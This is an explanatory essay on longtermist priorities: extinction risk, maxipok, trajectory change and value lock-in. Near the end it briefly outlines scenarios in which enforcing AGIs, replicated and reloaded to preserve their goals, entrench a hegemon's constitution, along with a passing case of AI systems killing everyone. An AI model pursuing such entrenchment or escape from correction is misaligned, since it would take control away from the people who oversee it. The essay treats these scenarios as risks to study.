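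Reducing the risk of extinction works like an enhancement. If humanity's chance of surviving the present dangers rises from 80% to 80.8%, a relative increase of 1%, the expected value of the future also rises by 1%. It is hard to do as much good through an advancement. For a species that would last a million years, Ord estimates that advancing all progress by one year is about as good as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks the improvement in survival would be much easier to achieve, since gaining a full year of progress might take as much work as everyone alive now does in a year.

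Enhancements have a different problem, since most improvements would happen eventually anyway. If a scientist makes a discovery twenty years before somebody else would have, the world benefits for only twenty years. Farming began independently in at least five parts of the world, so Ord thinks that whoever invented it first probably only brought it forward. The phonetic alphabet arose only once, and may have been a true speed-up. Saving a species from extinction can be a gain, because nobody could bring it back later. Preventing human extinction easily avoids the problem, since extinction is irreversible. An enhancement to humanity's values would avoid it only if later generations would not have made the same improvement themselves.

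Knowing what kind of change an intervention makes is not enough to rank it, as space settlement shows. According to an online summary of *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, settling space earlier would enlarge humanity's resources by a fixed proportion for the rest of time. That makes it more like an enhancement than an advancement, so it scales in the same way as reducing extinction risk. But a year's head start enlarges those resources by only one part in five billion, so it would have to be extremely cheap to compete. According to the same summary, when Bostrom ranked safety above speed, he assumed how much of each a given effort would achieve instead of estimating it.

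### When progress brings the end closer

The end date in Ord's graph may depend on how fast humanity progresses. If an outside event ends humanity, such as the Sun burning out or an asteroid striking the Earth, faster progress would not change the date. But if humanity ends because it invents a weapon that soon destroys it, or because it runs out of resources, advancing progress by a year would also bring the end forward by a year.

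An advancement then makes the future worse, because humanity skips a year at today's level and gets nothing at the end to replace it. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one fewer good song. The loss in the table is 1 unit, the value of the missing year. Skipping that year would be a benefit only if life today were bad overall.

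If nobody knows what will end humanity, the expected value of an advancement depends on the chance that the end date is fixed. Ord notes that if the final years are ten times as good as the present, the advancement breaks even when that chance is 10%. In the first case in the table, a 10% chance of gaining 9 units balances a 90% chance of losing 1. Any higher chance of a fixed end makes the advancement worthwhile.

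Progress might also carry humanity through a dangerous period more quickly. If an advancement of a year avoided a year of today's risk, humanity would be more likely to reach everything that follows. With 8 million units at stake, avoiding a risk of 1 in 8 million would make up for the lost year. This only works if the danger comes from time spent at the present stage, like the danger of keeping missiles on alert. If it comes from inventing a particular technology, an advancement brings the same danger sooner.

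Ord describes himself as an advocate for progress, but he objects that the usual case for it leaves out how humanity will end. He suggests that it may be better to advance some kinds of progress before others, for instance by improving institutions before making powerful technologies more widely available. Changing the order can affect how long humanity lasts, so it can be worth far more than making the same progress happen earlier. People who want more growth in general may not welcome the idea, because it could also mean slowing some technologies down.

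### Disasters that leave survivors

Parfit's argument gives extinction a special status because survivors of a smaller disaster could rebuild. Alexandrie and Eden test this with what they call the long-term value ratio:

long-term value ratio = percentage of future lives lost ÷ percentage of current lives lost

Extinction eliminates 100% of both present and future lives, so its ratio is 1. For a disaster that kills 10% of people, the ratio depends on what happens afterwards. If the population partly recovers, so that only 5% of future lives are lost, the ratio is 5 ÷ 10, or 0.5. If the population stays 10% smaller forever, the ratio is 1, the same as for extinction. If the deaths set off a further decline and 15% of future lives are lost, the ratio is 1.5. Extinction therefore has a higher ratio than a smaller disaster only if the population would at least partly recover from the smaller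 one.

Preventing a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity could be as good a use of money as preventing extinction, because of how governments already spend. Alexandrie and Eden assume that governments care only about people alive now, and divide their budgets so that the last dollar spent on each risk saves the same expected number of current lives. Since the disaster kills a tenth as many people as extinction, the last dollar spent on preventing it must reduce its probability by ten times as much. A longtermist with a little extra money can buy reductions in each risk at the same rates. If the disaster would eliminate 5% of future lives, a dollar she spends on preventing it does half as much good as a dollar spent on preventing extinction.

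The ratio depends heavily on this assumption. If governments do less to prevent extinction than saving people alive today would justify, the cheapest ways of preventing it are still available, and a dollar spent on them achieves more than the ratio implies.

For a disaster that kills people but leaves land, buildings and machines intact, the ratio depends on which of Alexandrie and Eden's three models of fertility is right. It is below 1 in the Malthusian model, where the population recovers, and exactly 1 in the model where social norms fix family size.

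In the remaining model, known as the Barro–Becker model, parents weigh their income against the time that children take up. The ratio of long-run to initial population loss can be above or below 1 in this model. With standard values for the model's inputs, the population partly recovers if the disaster kills fewer than about 13% of people. Above that level, the long-run loss is proportionally larger than the initial one. The ratio peaks at just under 2.4 for a disaster that kills about 35%, which would leave the population more than 80% smaller than it would otherwise have been. Alexandrie and Eden warn against drawing any conclusion from this except that ratios above 1 are possible. The historical evidence they cite does little to settle which model is right. The Black Death seems to have made ordinary Europeans better off, but both the Malthusian and the Barro–Becker models predict that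 survivors will be richer.

The case for extinction's special status thus depends largely on the Malthusian model, which describes modern families poorly. Since the Industrial Revolution, people have become much richer and had fewer children, and in many countries they now have too few to replace themselves. But natural resources could limit the population again. Groups that have many children might become a larger share of the population, or AI might expand the economy until it runs short of energy or land. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge that such futures could matter more than their probability suggests, because some of them contain the most people.

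Even in such a future, preventing extinction might not be uniquely valuable. If farmland limits the population, permanently ruining a tenth of it would leave the population a tenth smaller forever. Protecting the land could then have a ratio of 1, like preventing extinction. Preventing a nuclear war could too, if the war would destroy natural resources in the same proportion as people and capital.

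Donors can seldom choose which size of disaster to prevent. The summary of *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* notes that a dollar spent on pandemic preparedness lowers the chance of a mild epidemic, a catastrophic one and one that kills everybody. The right ratio for such spending is an average over all three. This makes it harder to show that either preventing smaller disasters or preventing extinction is the better use of money.

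## Is preventing existential catastrophe the only priority?

A longtermist can try to protect the future or to improve it. Nick Bostrom made the boldest case for protection, which began as an argument about delay. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many lives humanity forgoes for each second it delays settling space. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10¹³ stars. Bostrom supposes that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second, and that simulating a human brain takes 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support 10³⁸ minds at a time, so a century of delay means losing about that many lives, or roughly 10²⁹ per second. If there were only biological humans, ten billion per star, the loss would still be more than ten trillion lives per second.

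Bostrom concludes that safety is worth far more than speed, although these figures seem to make faster technological progress the most valuable thing anyone could work for. If the settled period lasted a billion years, a delay of ten million years would lose 1% of it, so raising the chance of settlement by one percentage point would make up for the delay. (The figure of fifty million years given earlier rests on a later estimate of how fast galaxies move out of reach.) Bostrom writes that for standard utilitarians, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Someone who cares only about people who exist now or will exist anyway has to weigh speed against safety, because people alive today may die of old age before they see the benefits.

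The argument compares making a great future begin sooner with making it more likely, but leaves out making that future better. Bostrom nevertheless proposed a general rule, *maxipok*, to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls it a rule of thumb for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole.

### Beckstead's adjustment

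Because this comparison was missing, Beckstead (2013) restated the case in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*. He accepts that the future is enormously valuable and that some actions reduce existential risk by more than a negligible amount. But he doubts it follows that which action is best depends mainly on how much each reduces existential risk. Preventing extinction would be better than improving social norms so that the future goes one millionth better, but the bigger problem isn't always the better one to work on. If one project has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction and another has a one-in-a-hundred chance of producing that tiny improvement, the second is worth ten times as much in expectation.

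Beckstead would replace existential risk in the argument with humanity's whole development trajectory. Averting a catastrophe is one kind of trajectory change in his broad sense, so his version is more likely to be true than Bostrom's, but it gives much less guidance. He thinks it favours broad work, such as improving education, science and politics, because people can seldom predict which small changes will last. For example, nobody could have foreseen the effects of Jesus's life. This is weak support for any particular reform, since its advocates still have to explain why its unforeseeable effects would be good on balance. Beckstead calls estimating the size of such effects extremely challenging.

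Beckstead accepts that later generations could repair most of what people get wrong today, but he makes exceptions for values and entrenched standards. People who inherit bad values may not see a problem, and replacing a poor standard may cost more than the improvement is worth.

Bostrom answered by e-mail, and Beckstead published the reply beneath his post. Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle more probable by weakening it, until one arrives at "do what is best" and "perfect sterility". He pointed out that getting stuck forever in a radically worse state already counts as an existential catastrophe. The concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, and less useful if they vary continuously. Extinction is clearly all-or-nothing. Bostrom mentioned the idea that many of the sufficiently good civilisations that survive would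 "over time asymptote to the optimal track", or get ever closer to the best possible course. He also granted that global values and coordination might vary by degrees and affect the long-term outcome by degrees.

### Existential impact and trajectory impact

*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, develops this exchange into a full argument against maxipok. It compares each action with a baseline in which the person wastes the money or time, and splits the expected value that the action adds into two parts:

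overall impact = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

- P₀ is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe on the baseline, and P₁ is the same probability if the person takes the action.
- K₀ is the expected value of the future on the baseline, given that no existential catastrophe occurs, and K₁ is the same value if the person takes the action.

The first part, (P₁ − P₀) × K₀, is the action's *existential impact*, which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. The second, P₁ × (K₁ − K₀), is its *trajectory impact*, which comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe occurs. The formula sets the value of a catastrophe at zero, so it leaves out actions that would make a catastrophe less bad.

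In a hypothetical case called Strong World Government, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero. It would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilisation 5% less valuable at every future time.

If the future is worth 1 when humanity survives without the government, and we ignore all other risks, then P₀ is 0.99, P₁ is 1, K₀ is 1 and K₁ is 0.95. The government's existential impact is 0.01 × 1, or +0.01. Its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1), or −0.05. The net change is −0.04, a loss of 4% of the future's value. Under maxipok, we should still choose the government, because a 5% loss isn't drastic enough to count as an existential catastrophe. By this arithmetic, the government would be worth having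 only if it removed a risk of more than 5%.

The arithmetic is correct, but the 5% is an assumption, and one hypothetical case is weak evidence against a rule of thumb. The paper therefore considers a more careful version of maxipok, which covers only the decisions with the highest stakes for the long-term future. In those decisions, any action that is near-best overall must also be close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieved 90% of the greatest possible overall impact would have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact.

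### Dichotomy

This version of maxipok needs a reason to think that trajectory impact is never large. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a newsletter piece on the same argument, identifies an implicit assumption called *Dichotomy*. Under this assumption, nearly all the probability lies in two clusters of futures, one with little or no value and the other with very high value, and no action can move the future outside them.

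*Beyond Existential Risk* allows that maxipok follows from Dichotomy if people can meaningfully change the chance of catastrophe and differences within a cluster are very small compared with the gap between the clusters. This may concede too much, because the differences must also be small compared with the change in risk that an action can achieve, which may be a tiny fraction of a percentage point. In Strong World Government, futures worth 0.95 and 1 are much closer to each other than to zero, yet the 5% difference outweighs the 1% risk.

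Bostrom's suggestion about civilisations approaching the best course might meet this demand. A civilisation that took ten thousand years to reach the best course and then followed it for a billion years would lose at most 0.001% of the possible value. One that settled permanently at 95% of that value would not be close enough.

### Would good civilisations converge?

The paper compares Bostrom's idea to a planet's gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. If any civilisation good enough to achieve 1% of the possible value would go on to achieve 90%, few futures would end up between those two figures.

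An immortal dictator with permanent control of the world is the main counterexample. The society he created could have almost any value, depending on what he wanted. He might learn what is morally valuable and not care. If learning it would change his aims, he could make sure he never learned it. Freer societies could also miss the best course if their members held false moral beliefs or could not undo earlier decisions. Cultural evolution might push societies towards a common pattern, but future people would probably understand the process well enough to work together against it.

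A better argument for convergence is based on growing wealth. A person has quasilinear preferences if each extra pound she spends on herself adds less to her utility than the last, while each pound she spends on something else, here doing good, adds the same amount. Suppose she gets 100 × ln(x) units of utility from spending £x on herself and 0.001 units from each pound she spends on doing good. She spends her first £100,000 on herself, because each of those pounds gives her more utility that way, and gives away the rest. If she has £1 billion, she gives away 99.99% of it. Even a weak wish to do good could therefore direct most of the resources of a very rich civilisation.

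But some selfish desires may not level off, such as a collector's desire to own ever more of the universe. The desire to be the richest person in the world levels off once someone has no rivals left, but several people who share it can compete without end. People who spend their wealth on moral aims may also have the wrong ones, and could fill space with temples to their favourite god. Dichotomy requires convergence to be almost certain, and these replies show that it isn't. They don't show how likely convergence is, and the paper gives no probability.

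### Does value have a limit?

Dichotomy could also be true because all very good futures are about equally good. *Bounded total utilitarianism* adds up everyone's wellbeing, then applies a function that always rises but never passes a fixed limit. One such function, with a limit of 1, is tanh(W/B), where W is total wellbeing and B sets the scale. A future with W equal to B scores 0.76, one with three times as much wellbeing scores 0.995, and one with a thousand times as much scores almost exactly 1. If nearly every surviving civilisation reached three times B, improving any of them would add little value.

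The idea of a limit has some appeal. The paper describes a *common-sense utopia* in which a hundred billion people live at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, and the natural world is restored. Intuitively, one should not give up this future for a 0.1% chance of a better one, however good, and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. A limit also offers a way to avoid fanaticism, because no outcome can then be good enough to justify a large sacrifice for a minute chance of achieving it.

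For Dichotomy to be true, however, the limit would have to lie in a narrow range, low enough that most surviving civilisations get close to it but high enough that the world isn't close to it already. A limit also makes the value of an action today depend on how well ancient societies or distant aliens have fared, which seems irrelevant. If there are very many aliens, humans can change the total only slightly, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a short enough distance. Somebody who believed in the limit would then act much like somebody who didn't, although she would care more about losses than gains.

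The remaining objection concerns futures that are worse than nothing. Suppose the solar system will soon be full of beings who suffer excruciatingly throughout long lives. A new technology will either end civilisation painlessly before this happens or make the hell ten times larger. If a hell ten times larger is ten times as bad, one should use the technology only if the chance of a painless end is above 90%. (The paper puts the condition as a chance below 10%, which seems to swap the two probabilities.) If larger hells are always proportionally worse, badness has no limit, even if goodness does. The value of bad futures would then vary enormously instead of clustering near zero, and making a terrible future less terrible could be the best thing to do.

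*Beyond Existential Risk* takes this further. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If common-sense utopia is close to the limit of goodness, a universe optimised for suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the utopia is good. Human survival would then be bad in expectation if the chance of such a universe were above 1 in 10²². This step is weak because its conclusion rests on a tiny probability. People who limit goodness to avoid fanaticism will want to avoid that too, perhaps by also limiting badness. The case against limiting badness rests on the intuition that larger hells are proportionally worse.

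### Are the best uses of resources vastly better than the rest?

Suppose the best use of energy and matter produces thousands of times more value than anything else a civilisation is likely to do with them. The paper calls this premise *extremity of the best*. A future devoted to that use would be so good that almost every other future would be worth close to nothing by comparison. The paper calls the most valuable product, whatever it is, "valorium". If pleasure is the only good, valorium might be whatever computer produces the most pleasure per unit of energy.

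The paper makes the premise exact by comparing two groups of likely uses. The top group consists of uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one, where efficiency is value per unit of resources. The lower group consists of uses with positive value that fall short of 90% of the 99.9th percentile. Extremity of the best is true if the lower group's average is less than a thousandth of the top group's.

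An argument for this claim has to be based on what future people are likely to make. The fact that most possible arrangements of matter are worthless does not support it, because most possible arrangements of metal are not cars, yet a car factory still produces cars.

The evidence on whether pleasure can reach extreme peaks is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there are signs that pleasure does too, which would make extreme peaks less likely. Both patterns could hold if pleasure levels off within one kind of experience, while some kinds are far better than others.

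The paper also offers a thought experiment in which one chooses between ten years as good as the best experiences of one's life and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who thinks the first option is better implicitly denies that the best possible experience is much more than a thousand times as good as the best in her own life. Most people would probably choose the first option, but they may be unable to imagine the second. Humans did not evolve to be happy, and other minds could have much better peak experiences. On theories that value knowledge or beauty as well as pleasure, it is even less clear how to compare the best experiences with ordinary ones.

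The paper recommends agnosticism, which seems right. That leaves this defence of Dichotomy stronger than the other two, but there is too little evidence for or against its premise to rely on it safely.

### Divided resources and uncertainty

Even if extremity of the best is true, different groups may divide up the future's resources. If the best use is a thousand times better than any other, and groups devoted to it control 30% of space, the future achieves about 30% of its possible value. Raising their share to 31% would add about one percentage point without preventing a catastrophe. The same reasoning applies if only some societies converge on the best course, or if individuals split their wealth between moral and selfish aims.

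This objection is the most convincing one in the paper, because it relies on an ordinary fact about politics and doesn't require an answer to the hardest questions about value. It is weaker if value has a low limit, because a small share of the universe might then be enough to reach that limit, as long as nobody used the rest to create suffering.

The argument from uncertainty needs more care. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to Dichotomy, with half of futures worthless and half near-best, and a 50% chance to the view that futures are spread evenly between those extremes. Overall, she gives a 50% chance to a future somewhere in between, so she doesn't accept Dichotomy.

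However, she might give Dichotomy more weight if far more were at stake when it is true. Judging this requires comparing amounts of value across moral theories, and philosophers disagree about how to do that, or whether it is possible. One method treats the difference between the best and worst possible outcomes as the same size on every theory. Another does this for a particular difference, such as that between the actual world and the same world with one more stubbed toe. On the methods the paper considers, a limit on value never makes the best futures better than they would be without one. But the stubbed-toe method raises the stakes if extremity of the best is true.

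*Beyond Existential Risk* argues that this way of comparing theories leads to fanaticism. If a theory on which the best use is a thousand times better than the rest deserves extra weight, then a theory on which it is a hundred thousand times better deserves even more, unless we think that theory is a hundred times less likely. The same reasoning applies to a theory on which it is ten billion times better, and the expected value of the best use may end up not being finite. This is a good reason to distrust the method, but not to think that futures are spread out. The division of resources is a stronger reason to doubt Dichotomy.

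### Surviving and flourishing

If futures do vary by degrees, the next question is how much they could be improved. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separates *Surviving*, the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from *Flourishing*, the expected value of the future if humanity survives. He measures Flourishing as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future, and multiplies the two to get the expected value of the future.

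MacAskill illustrates this with an 80% chance of survival and a future that, if we survive, is worth 10% of the best feasible one. These figures are close to his own views. Making survival certain would add 20% of 10%, or 2% of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% of 90%, or 72%. Raising the value of a surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

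| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from certain survival | Gain from perfect flourishing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

These ratios compare complete solutions, which nobody can achieve. MacAskill adds that one more percentage point of Flourishing is worth eight times as much as one more point of Surviving, but a point is a much larger proportional gain for Flourishing. A rise from 10% to 11% makes the future a tenth better, while a rise from 80% to 81% makes survival only an eightieth more likely. Improving either by the same proportion would do the same amount of good. A low score for Flourishing shows that there is a lot of room for improvement, but not that a given effort would do more good there than if it were directed at Surviving.

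MacAskill says much the same about tractability, which he considers the strongest argument against his perspective. He concludes only that the two kinds of work are roughly comparable. He argues in favour of Flourishing that fewer people work on it, since most people have selfish and moral reasons to avoid disasters in their own lifetimes. He also notes that a world that has only just escaped extinction is probably badly run, so its future is likely to be worse than average, which reduces the value of saving it.

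The 10% figure needs a defence, because common-sense utopia sounds close to perfect. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *eutopia* has at least 90% of that future's value, and a "mostly-great" future has at least 50%. They suggest thinking of a future's value as the product of many factors, so that one serious flaw can remove most of it. If seven factors each score 90%, their product is about 48%, which is below the threshold for mostly great.

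Some of these flaws would be hard for contented people to notice. A happy society might stay in the solar system when it could have filled a galaxy, or own conscious computer programs as property. It might fill the universe with blissful minds that know and achieve nothing, which would be a great loss if knowledge and achievement matter. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with grave injustices, such as slavery, and that many of them did not recognise these injustices as wrong.

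Whether these flaws cost half of the future's value or nearly all of it depends on one's moral theory. Staying in the solar system is a huge loss if a population's value is the sum of its wellbeing, but not if that value has a low upper limit. The argument is strong evidence that people can overlook serious wrongs, but weaker evidence that those wrongs remove any particular percentage of the future's value. *No Easy Eutopia* also acknowledges that if humanity would very probably reach a near-best future once it survived, there would be more to gain from ensuring survival than from improving the future in other ways.

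People discussing the essays online have raised doubts about the scale. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse admits to a possible "missing mood" in scoring futures this way. A future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value sounds barren, but it could resemble our own world with all the harm and pain removed. In a discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia*, a summary of the essay, a commenter objected that people don't agree on what "best" means. Someone replied that the work was exploratory and its tractability unclear.

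### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

Part of the dispute over maxipok is about how to define "existential catastrophe". If humanity were permanently confined to a future worth 10% of the best feasible one, it would have lost 90% of its potential. Bostrom could call that an existential catastrophe, while MacAskill would say that humanity had survived but failed to flourish.

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves 2023) surveys possible definitions of the term. If it covered only extinction, Greaves thinks it should mean the premature extinction of Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient (capable of experience). To include permanent tyrannies and other disasters that leave survivors, one can define an existential catastrophe as any event at least nearly as bad as premature extinction. This definition works only if premature extinction is very bad, which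 some moral theories deny.

If we define existential catastrophes by how things actually turn out, then helping someone cross a road would be one if it led, unforeseeably, to a permanent world dictatorship a century later. Greaves finds this arguably strange, and leans towards a definition based on the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value.

That definition can count the same catastrophe twice. Suppose a dictatorship is secretly permanent, and its subjects learn this years after it takes power. Their expectations for the future fall sharply when they find out, but the discovery only reveals the catastrophe. To avoid counting the discovery as a second catastrophe, Greaves asks how good the future would be if an event occurred, counting only what that event would cause.

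In her formula, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys more than a fraction α of the expected value that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. She accepts that α is vague, and says it might be 90% but 50% would also be reasonable. An event that destroyed 70% of that expected value would be an existential catastrophe if α were 50%, but not if it were 90%.

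The measure of loss matters as much as the threshold. With MacAskill's numbers, the expected value of the future is 80% of 10%, or 8% of the best feasible value, so becoming permanently stuck at 10% would be a slight improvement. Measured against the best feasible future, however, the same event would destroy nine-tenths of humanity's potential. Greaves tentatively suggests that the best understanding of "potential" makes the two approaches equivalent.

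A defender of maxipok could answer the world-government case by lowering the threshold α to 4%, so that the government would count as an existential catastrophe and maxipok would rule it out. But maxipok treats all existential catastrophes as equally bad, so it would also favour a 99% chance of extinction over a certain loss of 5%. The obvious remedy is to weight each catastrophe by how much value it destroys. With a low enough threshold, the rule then amounts to making the future as good as possible in expectation, which every longtermist of this kind already accepts. This is the sterility that Bostrom complained of. Maxipok gives distinctive advice only if "existential catastrophe" is defined narrowly, and a narrow definition requires Dichotomy or some other reason to ignore smaller losses.

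### If only extinction lasts

A different defence of maxipok holds that only existential catastrophe affects the long run, so trajectory changes are not worth pursuing. The usual reason is that the effects of everything except extinction eventually fade, including those of dictatorships, wars and changes in values. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that this supports a narrower rule of maximising the chance that civilisation of human origin survives. Under that rule, a permanent dictatorship would not be a special concern, because by hypothesis no dictatorship is permanent.

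The narrower rule would also give no priority to AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. If AI systems killed everyone and built a civilisation of their own, a civilisation of human origin would still exist. Greaves's definition of extinction differs here, because a civilisation of machines that felt nothing would not count as sentient life. But someone who relied on that difference would still have no reason to worry about a conscious machine civilisation with terrible values unless she thought those values could last. She would then have to accept that other changes in values might last too, including some that fall well short of catastrophe.

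## Can values and institutions be locked in?

Trajectory changes deserve priority only if some of them last roughly as long as civilisation does. Values are the usual candidate, since whoever controls the future's resources will use those resources according to what they care about. MacAskill defines *value lock-in* as an event that makes one value system, or a set of them, "persist for an extremely long time". *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (Schliesser 2022) quotes a passage in which he compares history to molten glass, which people can blow into many shapes while it is hot, but which may then set hard or shatter.

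According to Schliesser, MacAskill's contentious claims include that society is still fairly plastic and that values tend to be plastic early on and rigid later. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, illustrate the second claim with early Christianity. It may once have been an open question what Christians would think of infanticide, but the attitude they settled on lasted well over a thousand years. That is a long time for a moral belief to last, but only about a thousandth of the time a mammal species might survive.

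Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman give a more exact definition in *AGI and Lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that people can. Global value lock-in happens when the values that powerful actors might ever adopt shrink from a wide range to a much smaller one. This can happen before anyone knows which of the remaining values will prevail.

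In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill adopts this definition but prefers the term "persistent path-dependence" to "lock-in". "Lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave, whereas a ruler might be free to change everything and simply never want to. A persistently path-dependent effect could easily not have happened, lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably changes the expected value of the future. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post by a founder of Formation Research, uses a weaker standard and counts a feature of the world as locked in if it stays stable for centuries. By that standard, feudalism was locked in, even though it eventually ended.

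### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, offer a way to estimate how much an event matters in the long run:

value added = significance × persistence × contingency

*Significance* is how much better or worse a state of affairs makes the world per year, on average. *Persistence* is how long the state lasts. MacAskill and colleagues define *contingency* as the share of that time in which the state would not have existed without the event that caused it.

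MacAskill's best-known historical case is the abolition of slavery. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world is 10 units a year better without legal slavery, and that abolition lasts for 10,000 years. If another movement would have succeeded a century after the abolitionists did, the abolitionists are responsible for 100 of those 10,000 years. Contingency is then 1%, and their campaign added 10 × 10,000 × 0.01, or 1,000 units.

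If there was also a 10% chance that no later movement would ever have succeeded, expected contingency rises to 10.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%), and the campaign added 10,900 units in expectation. More than nine-tenths of that expected value comes from the chance that slavery would otherwise have lasted permanently.

MacAskill argues that abolition was contingent. Slavery was still profitable for Britain when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, so economic change does not explain the ban by itself, and he gives much of the credit to a campaign begun by a small number of Quakers. Many other countries abolished slavery later, but often under British pressure, so these later abolitions are weak evidence that abolition would have happened anyway. Farming was invented separately in different places, which is much better evidence that it would have arisen anyway.

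France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, after enslaved people in what is now Haiti rose in revolt. Napoleon restored it in 1802. The revolt makes it harder to give British campaigners all the credit for abolition, and Napoleon's decision shows that abolition could be reversed.

### A constitution that enforces itself

Even the most powerful rulers of the past died, could not precisely choose their successors' values, and could not build institutions that reliably carried out their wishes afterwards. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI could remove the last of these limits. Forethought retells their argument with a hegemon, meaning a country, company or alliance that dominates the world, which wants a constitution to last forever. The hegemon would:

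1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give the AGI the means to enforce it, for instance by designing every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single attack or accident could destroy it.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check that the AGIs now in charge still have the goals they started with.

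Earlier constitutions lacked the last step. Forethought compares it to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court. Two countries could also make a treaty permanent this way, if each could verify that the other's police and military AIs were loyal to the treaty.

The scheme depends on giving an AGI exactly the goal its makers intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson raises another doubt. Software is already immortal in principle, yet people keep changing it, and it tends to decay. Firms, cities and nations can also outlive their founders by centuries, but their values often change greatly.

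Reloading the original deals with changes inside the AGI but not with changes in the world around it. An AGI built in 2050 would have to rule on technologies and kinds of being that its designers never imagined, and its constitution might not cover them. Forethought expects such surprises to become rarer, because new inventions would stop at *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point at which society has discovered essentially everything it could, and because advanced AI would predict floods, diseases and political trouble much better than people can. But if technological maturity is thousands of years away, the constitution would have to remain workable despite surprises until then.

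### Rulers who do not die

Death has always limited how long one person can impose their values on a society. Forethought considers what could have happened if Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or to train an AGI that closely imitated him. He could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself, and without outside interference his regime might never have ended.

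Hanson replies that immortality does not make values stable, since people change their values even within an ordinary lifetime. A ruler who wanted to prevent this might be able to, because people could edit digital minds once they understood them well enough. Forethought gives the example of a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt his faith. Someone might also edit himself under social pressure, to prove that he could never adopt an opinion his neighbours find abhorrent.

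Rulers could choose their subjects' values as well. Most future minds will probably be AI systems, and their makers can choose the systems' values. Parents might one day be able to choose their children's preferences too. A dictator whose subjects were all designed to love him would not need to spy on them. The same technology could end moral progress in a free society. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances because older scientists die and a new generation takes their place. If moral progress works the same way, parents who made sure their children agreed with them would stop it.

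### Stars that nobody can conquer

Values could also last in a world divided among rivals, if defending territory became much easier than attacking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders an advantage until attackers found new weapons. But if star systems are still easier to defend than to attack once technology has stopped advancing, whoever settles one could hold it indefinitely.

The first division of space would then matter enormously, because it would decide who controls nearly all resources from then on. That would be the groups that are strongest when settlement begins if settlers keep whatever they reach first, or the richest buyers if governments auction the stars.

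This could happen soon after AI begins to speed up technological progress. Forethought estimates that in minutes or hours the Sun gives off enough energy to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each spacecraft could carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base on arrival.

Nobody knows whether defenders would have such an advantage. Even if they did, an owner who kept a star system for a million years might change her values, sell it or give it away. The first allocation would still strongly influence who ended up with what. Hanson adds that a civilisation from Earth would have to compete with aliens in roughly a billion years, so no arrangement would last forever. Most longtermists would still consider a billion years long enough to matter.

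### From ten years to ten million

Permanent control could be achieved in stages. For example, a new world government that can make itself secure for 10 years could use that time to secure itself for another 20, and those 20 years to secure itself for another 40. Forethought calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could therefore come long before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

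The result depends heavily on the assumption that each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. If the government had a 10% chance of failing in each stage, it would have a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, or 10,230 years, and a 12% chance of surviving twenty, or about ten million years. But the twentieth stage alone lasts more than five million years, so a 10% risk over that stage averages about 1 in 50 million per year, far lower than any government has achieved.

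To have a good chance of lasting forever, the government would also need the risk per stage to keep falling. If the risk were 10% in the first stage and halved at each stage after that, the government's chance of never failing would be about 81%.

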